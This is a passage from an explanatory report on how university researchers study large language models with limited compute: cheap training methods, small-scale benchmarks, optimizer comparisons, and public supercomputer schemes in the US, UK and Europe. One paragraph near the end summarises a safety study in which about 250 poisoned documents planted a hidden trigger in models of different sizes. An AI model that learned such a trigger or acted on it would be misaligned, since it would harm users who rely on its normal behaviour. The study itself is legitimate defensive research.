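At the start, p and q are equal, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the better response 100 times as probable as before and the worse one a hundredth as probable, the number inside σ rises to 0.92 and the loss falls to 0.34. A student can run this training with ordinary training code and two copies of one model.

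The paper's experiments used GPT-2 Large on film reviews and models of up to 6 billion parameters on other tasks. People soon applied the released code to Llama 2 and other newer models. In 2024 Meta used DPO to post-train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly 70 times as large as the paper's largest model.

FlashAttention spread even further, and PyTorch now includes it. Tri Dao, Daniel Fu and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published it in 2022. Attention compares every token with every other, so each attention calculation on a text of 8,000 tokens produces a table of 64 million weights. Standard software wrote this table to the GPU's main memory and then read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the small, fast memory next to the processor and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. It runs faster and produces the same output apart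 from rounding.

Unlike these two methods, most academic methods are never used in a company's training runs. Both methods removed a burden that large developers already had, and anyone could check the benefit in an afternoon.

### A language model in a day

In *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) asked how good a language model could get with one GPU in one day. Their rules allowed any transformer and any raw text, but no existing pretrained model at any point. The day didn't include downloading and preparing the text or the short fine-tuning at the end. The model had to be trained to fill in missing words, as BERT is, and they tested it on the GLUE benchmark.

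Their best GPU, an A6000, could perform at most 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations in the time, about a fiftieth of the capacity behind Google's original BERT-Base run. These are the scores on GLUE's development questions:

| Model | GLUE average | Film reviews (SST-2) | Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | Acceptable English (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, fully trained | 80.9 | 91.9 | 83.2 | 56.5 |
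| BERT's original recipe, one day on one A6000 | 52.2 | 81.2 | 56.3 | 10.3 |
| Crammed model, one day on one A6000 | 78.6 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 44.5 |
| Crammed model, two days on eight A6000s | 80.6 | 93.2 | 86.1 | 46.6 |

Geiping and Goldstein achieved that result mostly through small changes. They tried many published alternatives to the standard transformer, and nearly all reached about the same loss by the end of the day. Smaller models got through more text but learned less from each token, and the two effects roughly cancelled, as Kaplan's scaling laws would suggest. Shrinking the model, the obvious way to save compute, therefore didn't help. Keeping the model's size and making each step faster did, for instance by removing parameters that added little. They also fitted the learning-rate schedule to the single day and discarded text that the tokenizer split into unusually many pieces, such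 as web-page code.

The crammed model matched BERT on tasks with plenty of labelled data for fine-tuning. It was much worse at judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, and sixteen times the compute hardly helped with that.

Researchers still use the set-up to try out ideas. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) tests a new way to set a network's starting parameters, which raised the crammed model's GLUE average from 78.6 to 79.6. In *Slamming*, Maimon, Elmakies and Adi (2025) applied the one-GPU, one-day limit to speech models and found that their recipe also worked well with more compute. But a crammed BERT can't write text or follow instructions, so it is no use for most questions about current LLMs.

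### Learning from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge limits the amount of training text instead of GPU time. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, including speech to children, film subtitles and children's stories. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 150,000 times as much text as the larger track allows. The organizers, who come from universities and companies, want to encourage models that learn as efficiently as people do and to run a contest that groups with little money can enter.

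In the 2024 BabyLM competition, entrants who trained on the same text many times did better, which favoured those with more GPUs. Since 2025, a model in the main track may train on no more than a billion words in total, counting repeats. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) say they still don't cap compute itself because counting operations is harder than counting words, and the extra work might put people off. They acknowledge that a well-funded group can still try more settings before submitting, but others can at least reuse the winning recipe.

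The 2025 results suggest that the cap worked. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports no strong relation between training compute and score in either text-only track. Entrants most often tried curriculum learning, which typically means starting with easier text, but changes to the network or the training task did better. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks hid the words its model was worst at predicting.

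Progress in the main track has slowed, though. The best entry in 2025 scored 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 reached by versions of the 2024 winner that the organizers retrained under the new limit. Some entries came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but remained well behind it on tasks that need broader understanding.

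The 2026 challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the track when it was submitted, scoring 11 points above its baseline. Edman and Fraser had an LLM summarize the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese, so that each word carried more information. The rules count the words the small model reads, but not the vast amount of text used to train the LLM that wrote them. The result is useful for building good small models, but less useful for explaining how children learn, since children learn without a trained LLM condensing what their parents say.

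### A reasoning model for $20

Since 2025 a lab has been able to turn an open-weight model into a reasoning model cheaply. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mainly at Stanford and the University of Washington, collected 59,000 difficult questions and kept 1,000, each with reasoning and an answer generated by Google's Gemini. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set to produce s1. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours, which costs roughly $20 at $3 per GPU-hour.

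On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the original Qwen model solved 8 and s1 solved 15. s1 solved 17 when a program replaced its signal to stop reasoning with the word "Wait". Two more problems are weak evidence that this trick helps, but the jump from 8 to 15 is unlikely to be luck, and other tests also showed gains.

The $20 spent on s1 covers fine-tuning but not the pretraining of Qwen2.5, the model it was built on. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model of this size. Fine-tuning s1 took seven GPU-hours, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 350,000 times less. Fine-tuning on all 59,000 questions instead of 1,000 took more than 50 times as long, and the resulting model solved only one more competition problem. Muennighoff's team concluded that Qwen2.5 had already acquired most of the ability to solve such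 problems in pretraining, and that 1,000 examples were enough to bring it out.

In their TinyZero project, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For under $30, the model learned to try a combination, check it and try another, while a version with 0.5 billion parameters only guessed.

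Later work raised doubts about what such training teaches. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with correct rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points. With random rewards, the score still rose by 21.4 points. Llama models and the fully open OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Shao's team concluded that the training had mostly strengthened behaviors Qwen already had, such as working through a problem in code.

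Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave the same Qwen model the first 60 per cent of each question from that test. It completed the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Many of the questions had almost certainly been in Qwen's training text.

A student who had tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily have published a method that worked no better than chance. The obvious check is to repeat the experiment on a second family of models, which costs about another $20. Cheap post-training is a good way to find out what a pretrained model can already do, but it is much weaker evidence about how a model comes to reason, because that depends heavily on pretraining the student didn't do and often can't inspect.

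### Studying models instead of building them

A small model is the right tool for some questions. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that LLMs reveal nothing about human language because they would learn an impossible language, one no human community could speak, just as easily as a real one. Julie Kallini, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and four colleagues tested this claim in "Mission: Impossible Language Models" (2024).

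"Mission: Impossible Language Models" used the BabyLM text to make versions of English with strange rules. One version put the words of each sentence in random order. Another put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb, a rule that requires counting. A separate GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters was trained on each version. A model that size can make ten passes through 100 million words in two or three hours on one A100.

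The models learned ordinary English most efficiently. They did far worse on the shuffled versions, but only slightly worse on the counting rule. ACL gave the paper one of its best-paper awards. In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues ran similar comparisons with more languages and found no consistent separation between possible and impossible ones, so the question remains open. Ziv's group could afford to check the earlier work, which is seldom true of research on large models.

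Designing tests is also cheap, at least when the models are small. Charpentier and colleagues gave an award to a test of whether BabyLM models can detect when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on more text did better, but those trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

Small models can also lack what a researcher wants to study. Much work in interpretability concerns induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. After "Mary Smith", for example, they make "Smith" more probable when "Mary" appears again. They also help a model learn from examples in its prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that induction heads form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and a BabyLM model processes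 at most a billion words in training. The BabyLM organizers tried to replace fine-tuning with prompting in their tests but had to give up. Someone who wants to study induction heads needs a model trained for longer, though it can still be a fairly small one that another group has released.

### Do small results hold for large models?

Companies rely on small experiments too, because they can't afford to try every setting on a large model. But the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small model can ruin a large one. Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI worked out how to rescale the rate so that each training step changes every layer's output by a similar amount at any width. With the usual training algorithm, the rate for most layers should be inversely proportional to the width. If 0.008 is best at a width of 512, the rate at 4,096 should be 0.001.

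*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes a case in which settings chosen on a model with 40 million parameters also worked for one with 6.7 billion. The search cost 7 per cent as much as pretraining the large model. The rule doesn't cover every setting, and the best batch size (the amount of text per step) and length of training may still change.

Small runs can also help a developer choose training data. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections. It then compared the collections in pairs to see whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one. With small models of 150 million parameters, this was true about 80 per cent of the time. Results on some benchmarks were much easier to predict than on others, and results on one about social situations were hard to predict at every size.

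New methods are harder to judge. The optimizer is the algorithm that sets how the parameters change at each training step, and for years nearly everyone has used one called AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists many rivals whose inventors reported training models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, or more. Wen and colleagues knew of only one notable large model that had used any of these rivals by then.

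Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of the Muon optimizer. Muon came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the contest's records, which started at 45 minutes and fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes with Muon.

AdamW scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats the changes to a whole layer as a matrix G, which one can write as

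G = UΣVᵀ

where U and V give the directions of change and Σ gives their sizes. Muon drops Σ and uses an approximation of UVᵀ, so directions that show up only faintly in G get as large a step as the dominant ones.

Wen's team at Stanford compared Muon and nine other optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW. They found that much of the advertised advantage came from poorly tuned baselines. In one popular recipe, changing AdamW's learning rate alone made training twice as fast. The best rivals were still about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, little of the speedup would remain at the size of a commercial model.

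Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. The New York University group rescaled each optimizer's settings as the models grew, and found that Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared. They also explain that slightly bad settings can hide a real gain or create a false one because, if loss falls with compute to the power 0.05, a 2 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent difference in compute.

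Kimi K2 shows that Muon works at a trillion parameters, but not how much faster it was than AdamW, because measuring that would take a second training run with AdamW.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that Lion and Signum, which use only the sign of each weight update, could beat AdamW on small models trained with large batches, but lost that advantage at 720 million parameters. A group that had tested only the small models would have recommended the wrong optimizer for the larger size.

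A lab's hardware can also affect the answer through batch size. Wen and colleagues noticed that this benchmark ranked some optimizers above Muon, while their own tests put Muon ahead, and they traced most of the disagreement to batch size. The benchmark's group seems to have worked mainly on one to eight H100s, where small batches make sense. Wen's team had the equivalent of about 12 and used larger batches. Both results may be correct for the machines they came from, but companies train with large batches.

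### What remains out of reach

Academics can study most parts of a large model's development at small scale, but not how those parts work together in the full-size model. Nobody at a university can pretrain two leading models that differ in one respect and compare them. This matters most for abilities that only large models have, because small experiments can't show them. Wen's team had more hardware than most but stopped at 1.2 billion parameters, about a thousandth of Kimi K2's size. Pooling machines hasn't yet let universities train models that large. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) connected GPUs at several universities over the internet, and their pretraining experiments reached about a billion parameters.

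AI research agents could help small labs with work they struggle to staff. Togelius and Yannakakis complained that large projects need software engineering that earns academics no credit, and agents are increasingly good at it. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the training contest's record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by moving data through the GPU more efficiently, the same sort of engineering that made FlashAttention work. Two other AI systems had made earlier gains of 0.9 and 1.3 per cent. These gains are small compared with the fall from 45 minutes, which was mostly the work of people, though any record gets harder to improve as it falls.

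An agent that writes code quickly still has to wait for the experiment to finish. At 95 seconds a run, a lab with eight H100s could try a thousand ideas in little more than a day. Pretraining a billion-parameter model on four A100s takes weeks, and no agent can shorten that by much. Agents should therefore help academics most with small, fast experiments, provided the lab can pay for the tokens. But they also make these experiments easier for everyone else to run. A company can then test the thousand best ideas on a larger cluster, while a university group has to pick one or two.

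## Shared computers and openly built models

A university group that can't afford an experiment can apply for free time on a public computer or build on a model that a larger collaboration has trained and released with its data. Both options have improved a lot since 2022, but neither gives academics anything close to what the leading companies have.

### The American pilot

The US scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation and the White House science office launched a pilot in January 2024, mostly by setting aside time on existing supercomputers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that year that the machines' combined speed equalled that of about 5,000 H100 chips. But 87.5 per cent of that capacity was in one machine, Summit, which was due to close in October 2024. AI projects also got only part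 of the machines' time, which at full speed came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for all the projects combined, about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists what applicants could request in January 2026, and Summit is no longer included. The federally funded machines on the list have about 1,360 H100s or chips of the same generation, about 900 A100s and some older GPUs. Together they are roughly as fast as 2,000 H100s, so the pilot's public capacity seems to have shrunk by more than half while the number of users grew. The loss was smaller in practice, because Summit accepted only projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine. Still, Harvard's Kempner Institute alone has about 800 H100s and H200s, while the NAIRR machines serve researchers from the entire country, many of whom don't work on AI.

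Companies also contribute cloud computing, software and access to their models, but these offers are not always available. In January 2026, Microsoft and IBM were still providing cloud time, but the offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "On Pause".

To get time on a shared computer, a researcher writes a proposal of under three pages. At least two reviewers read it, and a committee with members from every organization that supplies computers assigns it to a machine, sometimes for fewer hours than she requested. She should get a decision within three months, and then has a year to use the time. A newcomer can instead ask for a small start-up award on one machine and get an answer in two weeks.

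By April 2025, the NSF had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). Some of the others were probably still under review, so these figures only roughly indicate unmet demand. By September 2026, the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*). Only some of them work on language. The examples in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* include identifying crop pests, planning cervical cancer treatment and testing whether AI systems can untie knots.

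That September, the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centres will build a single portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. They cannot spend the money on computers, because the award's terms, as listed in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, rule out buying infrastructure. New public capacity has to come from other projects, such as the $457 million supercomputing facility that the Texas centre is building for the NSF, which Antypas expected to open in the 2027 fiscal year.

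### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain has put much of its public AI computing into one machine, Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. Isambard-AI and a smaller machine in Cambridge are both part of the AI Research Resource.

Applicants choose a route according to how much computing time they need. The smallest award is 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to keep four or five GPUs running continuously. According to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the call from the national research funder, UKRI, staff sort applications into three tiers and give time to the top tier first, with priority for people who haven't used the machines before. If there isn't enough time for everyone, they allocate it partly by lot. Applications in the middle tier may also get some time by lot.

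A lottery can be a reasonable way to share access to a £225 million machine. Reviewers can't reliably rank two untried ideas that both look sound, and a strict ranking would tend to favour applicants with a record of similar projects.

Larger projects can apply for 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. A further call offered 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours for priorities such as nuclear fusion, materials and medical research, where a study of Welsh grammar would be hard to fit. Even for the smallest allocations, staff ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policies.

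In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of the scheme's first phase by the consultants London Economics. Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026) reports that 43 universities had run 414 projects and that there had been enough capacity for everyone. London Economics added that demand was already starting to strain that capacity. Later accounts support this. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Olson's *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (2026) reports that some applicants wanted ten times what was available. The machine runs at over 90 per cent of capacity, and academics get about three quarters of its time.

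In a May 2026 survey that Olson cites, 87 per cent of users said they couldn't have done their work without free access. People who depend on a free machine have an incentive to say this, but the figure is plausible for researchers who otherwise share a handful of GPUs.

Estimates of national demand are much less reliable. In a second report, the consultants Technopolis estimate that Britain currently uses 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and that public programmes meet about 15 per cent of demand. Even the lower figure would require 3.8 million H100s running continuously, more than a fifth of Stanford HAI's estimate for the whole world. Either the unit or the survey behind the estimate is wrong, so the 15 per cent figure shouldn't be given much weight.

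One of the largest language projects on Isambard-AI is UK-LLM, led from University College London. Its researchers are building models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, and studying how far LLMs generalize from their training text instead of memorizing it. They have used more than 500,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is over twice the compute used to train GPT-3.

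### EuroHPC

European governments buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which had procured 12 by April 2026. The fastest is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. It was among the world's ten most powerful systems in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Another large machine, Alice Recoque, should follow in France in 2027.

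Academics can apply for time on EuroHPC's machines through AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. Awards last six months. Experts review each proposal, and proposals that pass get time in the order they arrived, according to the grants directory Granted AI. This favors groups with a proposal ready to send, which tend to be groups that have applied before. EuroHPC doesn't say in the call how many proposals it rejects, but it warns that some parts of the machines may be unavailable because of high demand.

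### What one award can train

Isambard-AI supplied about 43 million GPU-hours in its first year, if it ran at 90 per cent of capacity throughout. That is an average of 43,000 for each of its roughly 1,000 projects, though most probably got less because a few very large projects pull up the average. A lab with four of the same GPUs would need well over a year to supply 43,000 GPU-hours.

The table compares several awards with Apertus, a fully open Swiss model from 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute under the 6ND rule is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute figures are based on an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each GPU, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴ for the A100s in the NAIRR award.

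| Award | GPU-hours | Compute, in FLOP | Share of one Apertus run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest British award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.2% |
| Average project on Isambard-AI | 43,000 | 6.2 × 10²² | 1% |
| One large NAIRR award (Hubble) | 200,000 | 9.0 × 10²² | 1.4% |
| Largest British award | 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 23% |
| Largest EuroHPC award to companies on MareNostrum 5 | 4,644,864 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 106% |

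The average project could pretrain one 5-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, well beyond what most labs could do on their own GPUs. An ordinary academic award would not be enough to train another model on the scale of Apertus, though a company could apply for enough computing time in Spain. The training would take at least a year, because Granted AI also lists a limit of 339,000 GPU-hours a month.

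### From BLOOM to Marin

Researchers can get more out of public machines by training one model together and letting everyone use it. The first big attempt was BLOOM, released in July 2022. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with the developers of 14 open models, reports that more than 1,000 people from 66 countries and 250 organizations took part. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government subsidized computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris.

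BLOOM, built by a public collaboration, has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI had built two years earlier. Its training text covers 46 human languages. Training used 384 A100 GPUs for about three and a half months, or 1.1 million GPU-hours. The organizers valued the French grant for this work at about €3 million.

BLOOM didn't match GPT-3's quality. In Stanford's HELM tests it answered about 30 per cent of MMLU's exam questions correctly, against 42 per cent for the original GPT-3 and 25 per cent for guessing. The comparison is a little unfair, since MMLU is in English and only about 30 per cent of BLOOM's training text was. BLOOM was also too large for its training data by the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published the month BLOOM's training began. The collaboration couldn't easily start again, because it involved a thousand people and had a fixed slot on a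 public machine.

Later projects had narrower aims. In 2023, EleutherAI built Pythia purely for research. It trained models of different sizes on the same text in the same order and released 154 checkpoints, or saved copies, from each run. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when a model learns a particular skill and whether a larger model learns it sooner.

The Allen Institute for AI trained part of the first version of its OLMo models in 2024 on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, training it on text in over 1,000 languages. The centre has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of its own, so public institutions controlled the machine, the data and the staff behind Apertus, which has been rare for a model this size.

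Marin, a project started at Stanford, makes its research process public as well as its finished models. Linåker and colleagues found that most open models follow a "develop-then-release" pattern, in which outsiders see nothing until the end. Marin's researchers propose experiments publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where others can criticize them before the run begins. Failed runs also stay public, so a student elsewhere can learn that a certain learning rate ruins a large model, without using a month of GPU time to find out.

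### An experiment that needs the training data

A researcher may want to know how many times a text has to appear in training before a model can reproduce it from memory. If she tests Llama 3.1 on a page of a novel, she can't determine from the model's parameters how often that page appeared in Meta's training text, or whether a correct completion was memorized or just easy to predict.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models to test how repetition affects what a model memorizes. The group, from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, started with 500 billion tokens of web text and removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with its test material. It trained one model on this text and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and benchmark questions added. A program decided at random whether each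 addition would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Passages that appeared 64 times were therefore no easier to memorize, on average, than those that appeared once, so if the model recited them more reliably, the repetition was the reason.

The researchers did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 and 500 billion tokens. A passage repeated the same number of times was harder to extract from a model trained on more text. In six further runs, they inserted the passages at different stages of training and found that a model could forget text that appeared only early on. They suggest that developers who can't avoid sensitive text should put it near the beginning of training.

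The inserted material made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller training set, so it didn't noticeably harm the models' general ability. The main doubt is whether the results hold for much larger models. Llama 3's training text was 30 times as long as Hubble's, and dilution might work differently at that length.

Hubble used a NAIRR award of 200,000 A100-hours, enough to run 64 GPUs for over four months. Other groups need far less computing to build on it. For example, several companies and academics have proposed methods for telling whether a given text was in a model's training data, which matters in copyright disputes. With most models, nobody can check whether these methods are right, but a student can download the Hubble models, run a method on a single GPU and check every guess.

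Checkpoints help in a similar way. Suppose a group wants to test whether legal text in the training data improves a model's summaries of contracts. With a fully open model, it could start from a checkpoint three quarters of the way through training and continue once with the legal text and once without. This would take two quarter-length runs instead of two full ones, though the result would apply only to legal text introduced late in training. With only the final parameters of an open-weight model, the group could add legal text afterwards, but it couldn't find out what the legal text already in the training data had contributed.

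Control over the training data matters for safety research too. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used Isambard-AI to train models on text containing some malicious documents. About 250 were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, although researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. Together with Hubble, this suggests that adding clean text may help prevent a model from reciting a passage but not from learning a planted trigger. Confirming this would require testing both in the same models.

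### How far the open models trail

The Allen Institute released OLMo 3 in November 2025. Its largest reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged about 77 per cent on the 2024 mathematics competition on which s1 had solved 17 of 30 problems. OpenAI had reported 74 per cent for o1 in September 2024, so on this test the fully open model was about 14 months behind o1.

On the 2025 edition of the competition, OLMo 3 scored 72.5 per cent. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 model of the same size scored 70.9 per cent after training on about six times as many tokens, so the Allen Institute's release of its data doesn't seem to have reduced OLMo 3's accuracy much. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in the same week as OLMo 3, scored 95 per cent. Most of the gap between it and OLMo 3 probably came from size and spending.

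Results on competition problems overstate how good a small lab's models are, because a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well on them. The gap with closed models is probably wider for agents that must work for hours unsupervised. Closed models have also improved a lot in the year since.

The lag of fully open models hardly matters for research that doesn't need the best model of 2026, such as work on memorization. But researchers studying why the newest agents ignore an instruction on the fortieth step may find that no fully open model can carry a task that far.

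### Who gets the time

Use of the free national computers is concentrated at the most research-intensive American universities. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at these universities made up about 71 per cent of users and used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

These universities also employ a large share of the people who need supercomputers, so an even split across all colleges would be a strange target. A fairer test would compare their share of supercomputer time with their share of computing researchers, which Allen and Taufer don't give. The figures also predate NAIRR and cover all of science.

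The application process probably adds to the imbalance, though. In its slides for applicants, NAIRR warns against failing to show that a team can work at the scale it requests, and asks whether the team has done so before. A group that has never had 64 GPUs can't say yes if it requests that many. It may also lack a staff engineer to estimate the computing hours it needs or fix the software. Start-up awards and Britain's priority for newcomers are sensible, inexpensive responses. Although the American operations centre brings no new hardware, its training and technical help could do more good than that suggests.

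### Reliance on chip and cloud companies

Public computing was meant to make academics less dependent on companies, but nearly all of it runs on Nvidia's chips. When Nvidia announced $250 million for AI safety research in Britain, critics warned that the money could deepen the country's dependence on American technology (Koopman, 2026, *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*). Open models also depend on companies. In 2025 Nvidia promised $77 million of a $152 million programme for the Allen Institute to build open models for science, with the NSF paying the rest. Marin has relied on TPUs that Google lends to researchers.

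Isambard-AI would go on working for years if Nvidia stopped selling to Britain, but an experiment that runs on a company's cloud credits stops when the company pauses them. Antypas calls the partnership with companies very advantageous because it gives researchers a wider range of equipment than public money alone could, and that may well be right. But a doctoral student shouldn't plan three years of work around a donated service that the donor can pause.

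Governments can also buy from more than one supplier. Zenith, the Cambridge machine that joined the British scheme in October 2026, came from a partnership with AMD and Dell. Having another supplier gives Britain some bargaining power, though AMD is American as well.

Universities can more cheaply reduce their reliance on companies' paid interfaces by running open-weight models for their own staff. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at VU Amsterdam that handles up to about 35 simultaneous users with two GPUs. Larger services had to limit the rate of requests once users began running agents. If public capacity runs short, academics go back to companies. In Australia, overstretched supercomputers are already pushing them towards private facilities that may not suit their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers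 under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026).

### Machines that age

Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026. Dawn, Cambridge's previous machine, fell from 92nd to 117th, and the British scheme stopped offering it to new applicants in October. The gap with companies is much larger than these rankings suggest. Olson notes that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at one data centre, about 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

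A computer that falls in the rankings is still as fast as it was, and anyone who could run Hubble in 2025 could run it again today. Age matters more when newer models no longer fit in the older chips' memory, or when researchers all queue for the newest chips. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes an American network of over 1,400 shared GPUs, from old gaming cards to H200s. On average only 21 per cent of its GPU capacity was in use, and a booking system for the A100s raised that to 31 per cent. In some places, spending public money on booking systems and support staff could therefore achieve as much as spending it on chips.

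A government that buys one big machine every six years will have a good one for two or three of those years. Smaller purchases every year would keep part of the system current, but no single project could use as many new GPUs at once.

### A telescope for language models

Physicists and astronomers faced similar costs long ago and began sharing instruments. Wei and colleagues named their Hubble models after the space telescope because of this precedent. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit, petitioned for a public AI laboratory modelled on CERN, with at least 100,000 of the latest chips. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost at least $3 billion.

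Fully open models resemble shared telescopes in some ways. Astronomers write proposals for telescope time, committees choose among them, and everyone can eventually use the data. Similarly, researchers can use the results of one expensive training run in hundreds of cheap studies.

But no company has built a better collider than CERN's main one, which physicists have used since 2008. A public laboratory that had ordered the 100,000 chips LAION proposed in 2023 would have had about what xAI had in Memphis in 2024, and it would be well behind by now.

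Physicists have to agree on what to build because part of a collider is useless, whereas a computing cluster can be divided among many projects. Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI computer, could train a model like Apertus in about five weeks, or one like Llama 3.1 405B in about seven months, if it did nothing else. To allow that, the British government would have to turn away hundreds of teams working on dementia, air pollution and other problems. Sharing the machine is probably a better use of it, but it means Isambard-AI won't produce a leading language model.

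NLP researchers also disagree about what to measure. A group studying Welsh and a group studying memorization need different training text, so no single shared model would suit both. Particle physicists, by contrast, could argue for one collider because their theories pointed to the same range of energies.

Sharing a facility, as astronomers share a telescope, works best when researchers want to examine the same finished model. The NSF funds one such service, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which runs very large open-weight models on a public supercomputer and lets researchers inspect and alter the calculations inside them. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills the memory of 25 H100s before it processes any text, far more than most labs could spare. Many groups can take turns using one copy, but the service depends on companies continuing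 to release models worth studying.
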